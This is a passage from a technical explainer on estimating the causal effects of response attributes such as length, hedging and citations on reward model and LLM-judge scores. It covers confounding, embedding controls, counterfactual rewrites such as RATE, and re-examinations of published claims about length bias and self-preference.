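Controlling for a measurement that the attribute itself affects can remove part of the effect an auditor is trying to estimate. Suppose an auditor is studying how citations affect the reward and controls for how helpful people rated each answer. If citations make answers more helpful, because readers can check the claims, then comparing equally helpful answers removes that part of the effect. The coefficient then covers only what citations do to the reward by other routes, which may be what the auditor wants to know but is not the total effect of adding citations.

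Controlling for length can change the question in a similar way. Adding concrete details makes an answer longer, but a regression that holds word count fixed compares a detailed answer with one that uses the same number of words for something else. Its coefficient therefore describes replacing other content with details, rather than adding details. The right comparison depends on the intervention the auditor has in mind, which the report should state.

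Controlling for a consequence can also create an association where there was none. Suppose 100 answers are split evenly among the four combinations of accurate or inaccurate, with or without citations. Accurate answers get a reward of 2 points and inaccurate ones get none. Citations have no effect on the reward, and comparing answers with and without them correctly shows no difference. Now suppose a rater approves any answer that is accurate or has citations, and the auditor controls for approval.

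All 25 approved answers without citations are accurate, because an uncited answer is approved only if it is accurate. Only half of the 50 approved answers with citations are accurate. Approved answers therefore average 2.0 without citations and 1.0 with them. The rejected answers are all inaccurate and uncited, so they can't be used to compare answers with and without citations. Controlling for approval gives an estimated effect of −1.0 for citations, which actually have no effect, while the estimate without that control would have been correct.

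Controlling for an overall quality rating is risky because raters see the whole response, including the attribute, which may partly influence their rating. A narrower label, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution, is less likely to change when someone adds a citation or a heading, but it covers less of what makes an answer good.

### Using the text itself as the control

An auditor could control for an embedding of the whole response instead of choosing individual controls, since every confounder in an audit is somewhere in the text, but the embedding usually contains the attribute too. For example, a simple classifier can identify a confident answer from its embedding, so there are no hedged answers with similar embeddings to compare it with.

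Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measure how quickly overlap disappears. Let e be the probability that a text has the attribute, given the controls, and let E be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the attribute from those controls. They prove that

share of texts with e between α and 1 − α ≤ E / α

If a classifier can predict the attribute with 1% error, then at most 10% of the texts have between a 0.1 and 0.9 probability of having the attribute. For the rest, nearly all similar texts have the attribute or nearly all lack it. An auditor can train a classifier and use its error on new texts as an upper estimate of E.

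In simulations that summarized each document by its topics, controlling for all the topics left 99.98% of documents outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues tried to fix this by using an existing method called LEACE to erase from the summaries whatever predicted the attribute. This restored overlap almost perfectly, but the estimate was the same as with no adjustment, with a bias of 0.110 on a true effect of 0.5. A confounder has to be correlated with the attribute, so erasing everything that predicts the attribute also erases the confounders.

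Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose a related method called residualisation. They predict each number in the embedding from the attribute, subtract the prediction, and use the remainder as controls. A simpler version drops the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which in their data carried much of the information about the attribute.

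The method needs three assumptions. After residualisation, the controls must no longer predict the attribute too well, which is the overlap condition. Texts that match on these controls must be nearly alike in every other respect, whether or not they have the attribute. And the outcome must not change sharply with small differences in those other respects. If δ is the largest remaining difference between matched texts with and without the attribute, and L is the most the outcome can change per unit of difference, the error is at most 2Lδ.

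In the running example with no controls, the share of good answers differs by 0.5 between long and short answers, so δ is 0.5. Each unit of quality is worth 2 points of reward, which makes the bound 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. The actual error is 1, the difference between −0.2 and +0.8. Calculating the bound requires δ, which an auditor can only learn by measuring quality, and an auditor who could measure quality would not need the embedding.

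Residualising doesn't reduce δ here. It subtracts the average quality of each group, 0.8 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones, from the quality of every answer in that group. Both groups then average zero, so a linear regression has no difference in quality to adjust for and returns +0.8. A more flexible method does no better, because the four kinds of answer now have the values 0.2, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.3. Each value occurs only among long answers or only among short ones, so the control determines length exactly, leaving no overlap between the two groups.

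Feldman and colleagues designed the method for a more favourable situation. They had a language model respond many times to each text in a set, with one of the model's internal features left alone or turned up by varying amounts. They kept only the texts that had produced both responses with a lot of the feature and responses with little of it. The two groups of responses therefore had much in common before any adjustment, and residualisation only had to deal with the side effects of turning up the feature.

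Their simulations showed much less bias with residualised embeddings than with full ones. However, they built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the controls contained everything relevant by design. The result supports removing information about the attribute when that information destroys overlap, but it is weak evidence that the method would remove confounding from an ordinary collection of responses, where better answers are also longer.

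Neubrander and colleagues instead mask the words that define the attribute before computing the summary. A review that reads "I loved this book" becomes "I … this book", which still shows that the review is about a book. In the topic simulations, masking cut the bias from 0.110 to about 0.009. With a language model and real Amazon reviews, it helped less in the hardest yes-or-no case, where the bias fell from 0.235 to 0.100. They also took the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking could not have hidden them.

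They then applied the method to 8,000 real complaints about financial companies to test whether hedged wording made a timely response less likely. The simple difference was −3.3 percentage points. After adjustment it was −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3. The true effect is unknown, so the smaller estimate doesn't prove that the adjustment worked, but it does suggest that little of the original difference can be confidently attributed to hedging.

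Masking works best for attributes that a list of words can identify, such as hedging. It is of little use for length, because every word in a response contributes to it.

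## How can one attribute be changed while the rest of a response stays fixed?

An auditor can edit each response to change one attribute, making a counterfactual pair, instead of adjusting for everything that accompanies that attribute. Both versions start as the same answer, so the auditor doesn't have to measure its quality. It is hard to choose the edit and to keep everything else fixed.

### Different ways to make an answer longer

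The effect of length depends on what the extra words contain, and published edits don't always match their descriptions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five biases, describes lengthening a concise answer with redundant phrases. But its sample edit turns a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a longer one that recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. Neither detail was in the original, so a reward model that scores the longer version higher may be rewarding the extra information.

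*DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models rely less on surface cues, uses a narrower edit. It only shortens answers, cutting redundant text while keeping the main answer. It then discards any shortened version that shares too few words with the original and, for some kinds of task, any that has lost a number. This comes closer to measuring the effect of padding, although the number check would not detect a deleted warning.

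*One Bias After Another* varied length in solutions to maths problems, which can be made longer without becoming less correct. The researchers used a language model to expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then checked how often reward models preferred them to incorrect solutions of about 184 words. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was verbose, while several newer ones picked it less often. The final answer stayed the same, but the roughly 300 added words could have contained useful steps or clutter.

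Hu, Song and colleagues (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 2024) tried to separate these possibilities. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

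Hu and colleagues tested how length affects a judge's preferences on 805 instructions. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so an unaltered answer would win 50% of the time. Answers pasted three times were much longer but contained no more information. They won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

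The experiment shows convincingly that some ways of lengthening an answer help and others hurt, but it supports the two-part formula less strongly. GPT-4 wrote the detailed and concise answers from new instructions rather than by editing the ordinary ones, so they may also have differed in accuracy or organisation. Pasting an answer three times keeps the information fixed but adds an obvious defect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

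### Direct and indirect effects

An attribute has an indirect effect when changing it also changes something else that the reward model responds to. The rest of its effect is direct. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 points for every 100 extra words and adds 0.4 for every relevant new fact. Padding an answer with 100 words that add no facts changes its reward by −0.1, the direct effect of length. Adding 100 words that contain two relevant new facts changes the reward by −0.1 + 0.8 = +0.7, where the 0.8 is an indirect effect of length through the added facts.

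Both numbers correctly measure the effects of interventions, but the interventions differ. An auditor needs the first number to check whether the reward model rewards padding, and the second to find out what happens when writers say more.

Indirect effects are easy to confuse with confounding because both involve something that accompanies the attribute. Here the edit added the new facts. In the earlier example, long answers were more often correct because of who wrote them, and editing their length would not have made them correct.

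Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, draw a related distinction for readers' reactions to text. The "natural" effect of humour in film scripts compares funny scripts with unfunny ones, including whatever else usually goes with humour, such as optimism. The "isolated" effect gives both groups the same distribution of everything else:

isolated effect = E[R(W = 1, rest) − R(W = 0, rest)]

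For a reward model, the natural effect is the observational association. The isolated effect is the average treatment effect (ATE) if the rest of the response is drawn from the whole dataset, and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) if it is drawn from responses that have the attribute.

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect by statistical adjustment, which has the problems with text described earlier. Editing is meant to estimate the same effect by building pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute. When the attribute is length, though, the auditor still has to decide whether information is part of the attribute or the rest of the response.

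### Fixed templates

The simplest edits use the same words in every response. For each question, *One Bias After Another* compared the same answer after "The answer is" and after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In another test, it added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the end of the response.

If an edit only adds fixed words to a response, anyone can see exactly what changed. The edit is easy to apply to thousands of responses, and another team can repeat it word for word. Because it leaves the original text alone, it can't accidentally correct a spelling mistake, and any change in the reward comes from the added words.

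Even so, the added words may change more than the auditor intended. The hedged opening has ten words and the plain one has three, so the edit also changes length slightly. An auditor could test for an effect of length by adding a neutral opening of about ten words to the same answers. A hedge can also clash with what follows. "I'm not entirely sure" reads naturally before a one-word answer but oddly before a complete proof, and a reward model might penalise the inconsistency rather than the uncertainty.

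A template also tests only one way of expressing an attribute. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how language models express uncertainty, a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with phrases that stress certainty, and −1.86 to statements with hedges. If these differences were causal effects, changing a hedged statement to a plain one would add 5.89 points, and then adding a phrase that stresses certainty would subtract 3.21. An auditor could report that the reward model rewards or penalizes "confidence", depending on which two wordings the template used.

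Using several templates helps with this, but some attributes can't be changed with a template. For example, no fixed phrase makes every answer more complex, more helpful or more positive in tone.

### Rewrites by a language model

For those attributes, auditors usually ask a language model to rewrite each response. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter, "but change *nothing* else". This method can handle almost any attribute that someone can describe, and it fits the new wording to each response. It is also fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

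A language model asked to change one attribute of a response doesn't reliably leave the rest unchanged. GPT-4o corrected typos without being told to. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so Reber and colleagues added a warning to the instructions. Some responses also had no sensible counterfactual. One was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two changes of sentiment, it asked about folding them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

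*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of LLM judges, splits the difference in score between an original and its rewrite into four parts:

difference = intended change + accidental change in quality + other unintended changes + judge noise

Noise matters for LLM judges, which can give different verdicts on the same text, but hardly at all for a reward model. The two middle parts are off-target changes. A rewriter that drops a correct step while shortening a proof also changes its quality, and one that adds bullet points changes something else. *VoirDire* allows these errors but requires them to be small compared with the intended change. That is harder to achieve when the reward model barely responds to the attribute, since even a small off-target change can then affect the score more than the intended change does.

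*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes in words what a reward model responds to. It tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that ask the user to clarify. A rewriter edited a poor answer to "Why are waves always on land?" by adding a question about which kind of wave the user meant, and the reward rose by 2.5 points. But the edit also removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. When the rewriter removed a request for clarification from a better answer, the reward fell by only 0.3 points.

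### Comparing one rewrite with another

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, accepts that rewrites are imperfect and tries to make their errors cancel. The obvious approach is the single-rewrite estimator, which compares each original with its rewrite. Let Re(y, 1) be response y rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to lack it. The estimated effect is then

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

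R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if it doesn't

In both cases, only one of the two texts has been through the rewriter, so anything the rewriter does to every text it rewrites, such as correcting the spelling, counts towards the measured effect.

Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with film reviews, where the attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" so that the review started with a consonant, but it also corrected the typos. The new version scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points.

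RATE then has GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite to restore the attribute. The review now begins "It was great to see", still has no typos, and scores −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as one would expect for a review's first letter.

In general, RATE uses the original only as a starting point and estimates the effect as

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

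R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

The average of the first line over responses with the attribute estimates the ATT. The average of the second line over responses without it estimates the ATU. The average of the two, weighted by group size, estimates the ATE.

This works even if the rewriter leaves some typos in place. In another misspelt review, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence in both rewrites and left the rest full of errors. The three versions scored 0.0520, 0.0618 and 0.0620, which is a much smaller scale. The single-rewrite estimate is −0.0098, but the RATE estimate is +0.0002 because both rewrites contain the same remaining typos.

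### Why the errors can cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the attribute W, properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it might change (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it adds the attribute or removes it, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution. The second is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts, one for W and Z and one for ξ:

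R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Take a response that has the attribute, and let ξ₀, ξ₁ and ξ₂ be its changeable properties in the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. The two estimates are then

one rewrite: A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + [B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁)]

two rewrites: A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) is the true effect, because a perfect edit would leave B unchanged. The bracket in the first line compares the author's spelling with the rewriter's, and these can differ systematically. In the second line, ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, so B has the same average for both and the bracket averages zero, although the errors may not cancel for each response. If the responses are also an independent sample and the reward is bounded, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

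Reber and colleagues say that these conditions are sufficient and that the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all. In practice, either condition could fail. Suppose each rewrite corrects 60% of the typos it finds. The first rewrite then keeps 40% of the original typos and the second only 16%, so the second scores better for reasons unrelated to the attribute. This raises the estimate for responses that started with the attribute and lowers it for the others. An auditor can check whether such changes are building up by making a third rewrite, which has the same attribute value as the first and should score the same on average.

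The second assumption fails if the attribute's effect depends on something the rewriter changes. For example, if the rewriter adds headings to everything and the reward model scores longer answers higher only when they have headings, RATE will estimate a positive effect of length. That estimate would be correct for answers with headings but not for the originals.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, instead rewrites each original in both directions, for example to sound more confident and less confident, and compares the two results. Both versions are one rewrite away from the original, so corrections can't build up over successive rewrites. Like RATE, this design removes the general effect of rewriting, but only if the rewriter makes similar off-target changes in both directions. It also measures a wider gap, because the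 more confident version may be more confident than the original.

### Two tests with known answers

Auditors rarely know the true effect of an attribute, so Reber and colleagues built tests where they could predict it. In the first, described earlier, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model. As the share of misspelt words rose, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, like the simple difference in averages, while RATE stayed near zero. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for this test but not the number of reviews.

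The second test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. Like a reward model, it takes a text and returns a number, but this number measures how positive the text is, so length should hardly matter. Reber and colleagues sorted film reviews into four groups by length and sentiment, then sampled from each group to create a series of datasets. Half of the positive reviews were long in the first dataset, and all of them were in the last, where all the negative reviews were short. The paper's text gives the sample size as 9,374, although the published counts, which leave out reviews too long for the classifier, add up to about 9,150 per dataset.

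| Estimator | Typos tied to an opening vowel | Length tied to positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Increasingly negative | Changed strongly with the correlation |
| One rewrite | Increasingly negative | Near zero, but increasingly negative |
| Two rewrites (RATE) | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |

The single-rewrite estimator did much better in the second test than in the first. It may still drift because rewriting makes a review's sentiment clearer, so that positive reviews score higher and negative ones lower. These errors average out if long and short reviews are equally likely to be positive, but if all the long reviews are positive and all the short ones negative, they push every comparison in the negative direction.

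These tests are good evidence that RATE removes errors like typo correction, but much weaker evidence that it removes errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Changing a review's first letter doesn't require adding or removing content, so the rewriter is unlikely to treat the two directions differently. The length test does require changes in content, but a sentiment classifier's score doesn't depend on whether a longer review contains more information, while a reward model's score might.

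### When shortening and lengthening are not opposites

Shortening an answer deletes content, and the rewriter has to invent new content to lengthen it again, even if the original was long because its author knew a lot. Comparing the shortened and re-lengthened versions then measures the value of the rewriter's additions, which may be higher or lower than the value of what the author wrote.

Reber and colleagues give the example of an answer, about 70 words long, explaining why shaking one's limbs after stretching feels good. It scored 0.113. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 115 words, mostly by spelling out the same explanation, and the score rose to 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened that version to about 55 words, and the score rose again, to 0.138. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated length effect of +0.013, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −0.011. The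 last version was also shorter and more tightly written than the original, so the second edit did not exactly reverse the first.

A test of helpfulness shows a more serious failure. A user asked for a numbered list of hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer gave five, with their chart positions. The unhelpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When GPT-4o rewrote this to be helpful again, it added a friendly opening but no songs. The original scored 0.102, the unhelpful rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043, but RATE's is only 0.009, because the second rewrite didn't restore the songs that the first had removed. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here.

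An example shows how much the direction of a rewrite can matter. Suppose length has no direct effect on the reward, but making an answer longer or shorter adds 0.5 points because the rewriter also tidies the text. Lengthening adds another 0.3 because the rewriter includes useful facts. The auditor wants to measure the direct effect of length and has equal numbers of long and short answers.

| | Short answers (ATU) | Long answers (ATT) | All answers (ATE) |
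|---|---|---|---|
| True direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One rewrite | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.15 |
| Two rewrites | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

RATE removes all of the 0.5, which greatly improves the estimates for the two groups. But it keeps all of the 0.3, while the single-rewrite average contains only half of it, so rewriting twice makes the ATE worse here. An auditor who counts new facts as part of "length" could accept the 0.3 as an indirect effect, but its size would still depend on how many facts this rewriter adds.

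It's hard to tell from scores alone whether this happens in practice. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their length rewrites. The longer version scores higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons, by 0.019 on average. It scores higher in five of RATE's comparisons, and the average difference across all eight is 0.002. The four short answers all scored higher after GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened them, by 0.025 on average. The four long answers, which it shortened and then lengthened, scored 0.009 lower on average.

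That asymmetry could mean that the errors depend on direction. It could also mean that the short originals were sloppier and gained more from tidying, which RATE's assumptions allow. One of them had no capital letters in its opening sentences. Scores of this kind couldn't settle the matter even if there were thousands of answers instead of eight. The auditor would have to look at the texts and count, for example, how many claims each rewrite added or dropped.

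There is some direct evidence that attributes are easier to add than to remove. He and colleagues had a language model rewrite 50 pairs of responses, and a judge rated each rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else. Rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, while those that removed one averaged 7.97. A second judge's averages were 9.44 and 8.43.

They then had a language model quote the passages that showed the behaviour before the rewriter edited them, and dropped behaviours that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses. The first judge's ratings rose to 9.60 and 9.32, and the second's rose to 9.49 and 9.19. This suggests that pointing the rewriter to specific passages helps, although some of the gain may have come from dropping the unclear cases. Pointing to passages would also help less with length, which isn't confined to any one passage.

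### Do different rewriters agree?

Another check is to repeat the edits with other language models. If an effect appears with only one rewriter, a likely cause is the way that model rewrites text. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They told the rewriters to make minimal edits, keep the approximate length, style and tone, and leave any mistakes in place. They counted an effect as established only if the edits from at least two of the three rewriters supported it.

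To save money, they used the original response as the version without the attribute. Their estimates therefore use a single rewrite, lack RATE's correction, and depend on the edits being small. For most of the 17 attributes they tested, few original responses already had the attribute, but for one attribute, 33% did. Adding an attribute to a response that already has it changes little, so these cases would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

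Wang and colleagues ran several checks on the edits:

- **Presence of the attribute.** For 16 of the 17 attributes, a language model found the attribute in at least 91% of the rewrites. For the remaining one it was 77%.
- **Size of the edit.** GPT-5-mini rated how well each edit changed only the attribute. Between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10, although GPT-5-mini was also one of the rewriters.
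- **Recognisability.** Another model tried to guess the attribute from pairs of originals and rewrites. A judge rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right.
- **Agreement on individual responses.** Across 4,320 edits, the changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53.

A correlation of about 0.5 means that one rewriter's results account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. The change in reward for a single response therefore depends as much on the particular rewrite as on the attribute. Averages over many responses can still agree closely, as they did for precisely defined edits. Putting three spaces between words raised the average reward by 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 points with the three rewriters. Ending with "Hope this helps!" raised it by 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88.

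The estimated effects varied much more between rewriters when the attribute was described more loosely. For answers suggesting TikTok ideas, one attribute was the use of long, multi-sentence bullet points instead of short, punchy lines. Its estimated effects were 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99 across the three rewriters. This was also the attribute that appeared in only 77% of the rewrites. The likely reason is that the instructions were contradictory. The rewriters had to make the bullet points longer while keeping the answer about the same length, and they may have made different edits to do so.

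This kind of disagreement is useful because it shows that the description does not yet define a single intervention. Agreement is harder to interpret, because if all three models correct the same typos, or add facts whenever they lengthen an answer, they will agree on a wrong estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using several rewriters can't guarantee that an attribute is separate from everything else.

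## When have correlational claims of bias misled?

Researchers can use rewriting to check claims that rest on correlations, and several claims about reward models and LLM judges have failed such checks. These cases can't show how often correlational claims fail, because researchers are probably more likely to write up a check that overturns a claim than one that confirms it.

### Effects that shrink under intervention

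Reber and colleagues compared the simple difference in average reward with RATE, their method based on two successive rewrites, for several reward models near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark. They examined sentiment in IMDB film reviews, complexity and helpfulness in HelpSteer, and length in ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Because reward models use different scales, they reported each difference in standard deviations of the reward.

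Across the reward models, the simple difference was much larger than the RATE estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons.

They plot these results as bars without printing the values, but their appendix lists the rewards that one model, ArmoRM, gave to some randomly chosen responses, and these show the same pattern. Among the eight ELI5 answers discussed earlier, the four long ones score 0.014 higher on average than the four short ones, but the average RATE estimate was only 0.002. Among eight film reviews, the five positive ones score 0.003 lower than the three negative ones, but RATE estimates that positive wording adds 0.007. Eight responses are far too few to measure either effect, but they show that the simple comparison can overestimate or underestimate an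 effect.

According to the omitted-variable formula, a confounder can make a correlation overstate or understate an effect. People who write long answers on ELI5 may know more about the subject, which would inflate the association with length. Unhappy film reviewers may give more specific reasons for their opinions, which would hide part of any effect of positive wording. These explanations are guesses, since the experiment didn't identify the confounders.

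GPT-4o may also have added fewer facts than people do when they write long answers, as in the earlier stretching example. The small RATE estimate is therefore good evidence that elaborating on the same facts has little effect on these reward models' scores, but weaker evidence that adding new facts has little effect.

The difference matters when developers claim to have fixed a bias. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to address several suspected biases in FsfairX, including one towards length. Its model looks like a clear improvement by the simple comparison, but RATE shows a smaller improvement in length bias. Reber and colleagues add that the new model may have accidentally started to penalise complexity.

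One might expect confounding to cancel when two reward models score the same answers, but it doesn't. In the simple case with one omitted property, subtracting the first model's slope from the second's gives

change in slope = (b₂ − b₁) + (c₂ − c₁) × d

The dataset fixes d, the relation between length and the omitted property, but the two models can respond to that property differently. The slope for length therefore falls if the new model responds less to length or to something that accompanies it. For example, a new penalty on complexity could lower the slope, because complex answers tend to be long. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened with NCSOFT's model, but it would explain why the simple comparison showed a larger improvement than RATE did.

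Research on LLM judges contains a similar overstatement. Several studies reported that judges favour their own answers even when those answers are worse. But a judge that got a question wrong may also struggle to recognise the right answer, and so might vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question.

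On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the judge Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 33.5% chance, 7.6 points less than it gave the replacements. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. However, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points, down from 43.5.

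Swapping one answer for another is a cruder intervention than editing an answer, because the two answers can differ in style and in how wrong they are. But it does remove the judge's own authorship, the supposed cause of the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by statistical adjustment. Of the ten judges, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave other models' selections. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the gap probably reflects the quality of those selections.

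### Reward models that penalise verbosity

An association can also have the wrong sign. The maths experiment in *One Bias After Another* shows this by varying length while holding correctness fixed. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The researchers had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, so that the two sets had similar average lengths. They then told the same model to explain every step of the correct solutions more fully but keep the same answer, which made these solutions nearly three times as long on average.

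Five reward models scored all three solutions to each problem. In the table, accuracy is the share of problems where the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one. The incorrect solution is the same in both comparisons, so a reward model that tracked only correctness would have the same accuracy in both columns. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a broader benchmark the researchers used for a different check.

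| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Change in points | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

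An auditor who looked only at the correlations would report that all five reward models favour long answers. The experiment supports this only for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five. DeBERTa's accuracy on concise solutions is no better than chance, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose ones doesn't show it recognises correct maths. It would probably also score a verbose wrong solution above a concise right one, but the experiment included no verbose wrong solutions to test this.

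The other four are less likely to choose the correct solution when it is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the researchers conclude that this can overcorrect. AllenAI's model had the largest drop, scoring the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one only 56.2% of the time, yet its correlation between reward and length is higher than for two of the Skywork models.

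The correlations and accuracies come from different responses, so the comparison is imperfect. RewardBench2 also covers chat and safety, where a reward model might respond differently to extra words. However, another result from the same paper suggests that much of the correlation comes from something other than length. The researchers took 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and correlated reward with length among answers to the same prompt. The absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.10 across the five reward models, and 0.076 on maths problems.

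These correlations are much weaker than those on RewardBench2, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. This could be because the RewardBench2 figures pool answers to different prompts. Also, 64 candidates for the same prompt may vary less in length, which would weaken a correlation even if length affected the reward just as strongly.

"Reward models prefer long answers" is therefore false as a general claim. It holds for an older model on this task, but four newer ones prefer the shorter version when a language model expands a maths solution. They might still favour longer answers elsewhere, for example when the extra words add information the user asked for. Describing length bias accurately requires specifying the reward model, what the extra words contain and the kind of question being answered.

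### Explanations that fit the scores but fail the test

Auditors can also start from the scores and look for an explanation. They take two responses to the same prompt and ask a language model why one scored higher than the other. This is a correlational method with a sample of two. The responses may differ in dozens of ways, and every difference correlates perfectly with reward.

He et al. tested how well such explanations hold up. They took 300 pairs of responses for each of three reward models, and GPT-4o proposed three explanations for each pair, such as that the reward model favours answers with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini then added the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed both tests if the first edit raised the reward and the second lowered it.

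They also gave a language model each explanation and asked which of the two original responses fitted it better. The last column shows how often the language model picked the response the reward model had scored higher.

| Reward model | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Passed both | Explanation fitted the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
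| Skywork (1.7B) | 49.8% | 44.3% | 35.0% | 79.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 48.8% | 46.9% | 38.1% | 76.9% |

GPT-4o's explanations fitted the original scores about three-quarters of the time, but only 35% to 38% of them passed both tests. Any score change in the expected direction counted as a pass, however small. If a reward model ignored a behaviour, accidental changes during editing would still move its score in the expected direction about half the time, so about a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by luck.

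An explanation can also pass an intervention test for the wrong reason. One explanation was that the reward model favours answers that address the question directly before giving context. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response was a muddled paragraph that said cattle had "wings or the ability to fly". Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the reward by 2.7 points. The edit made the answer more direct, but it also added a clear, correct statement that the answer had lacked, which could explain the increase.

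Failed edits are unlikely to explain most of the failures. As described earlier, two LLM judges rated this procedure's edits above 9 out of 10 on average, although those edits tested explanations from a specially trained model, not GPT-4o.

However, many explanations probably never led to an edit. The procedure discards an explanation if the behaviour isn't clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response, and it lets the editor decline if no suitable edit exists. For two of the reward models, the published percentages match whole numbers out of 900, the total number of explanations, so discarded explanations and declined edits appear to count as failures.

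The pattern of failures fits this. Between 41% and 46% of explanations failed both tests, compared with an expected 25% or so if the reward moved at random. Part of the excess may also come from proposals that got the direction wrong, naming behaviours the reward model penalises.

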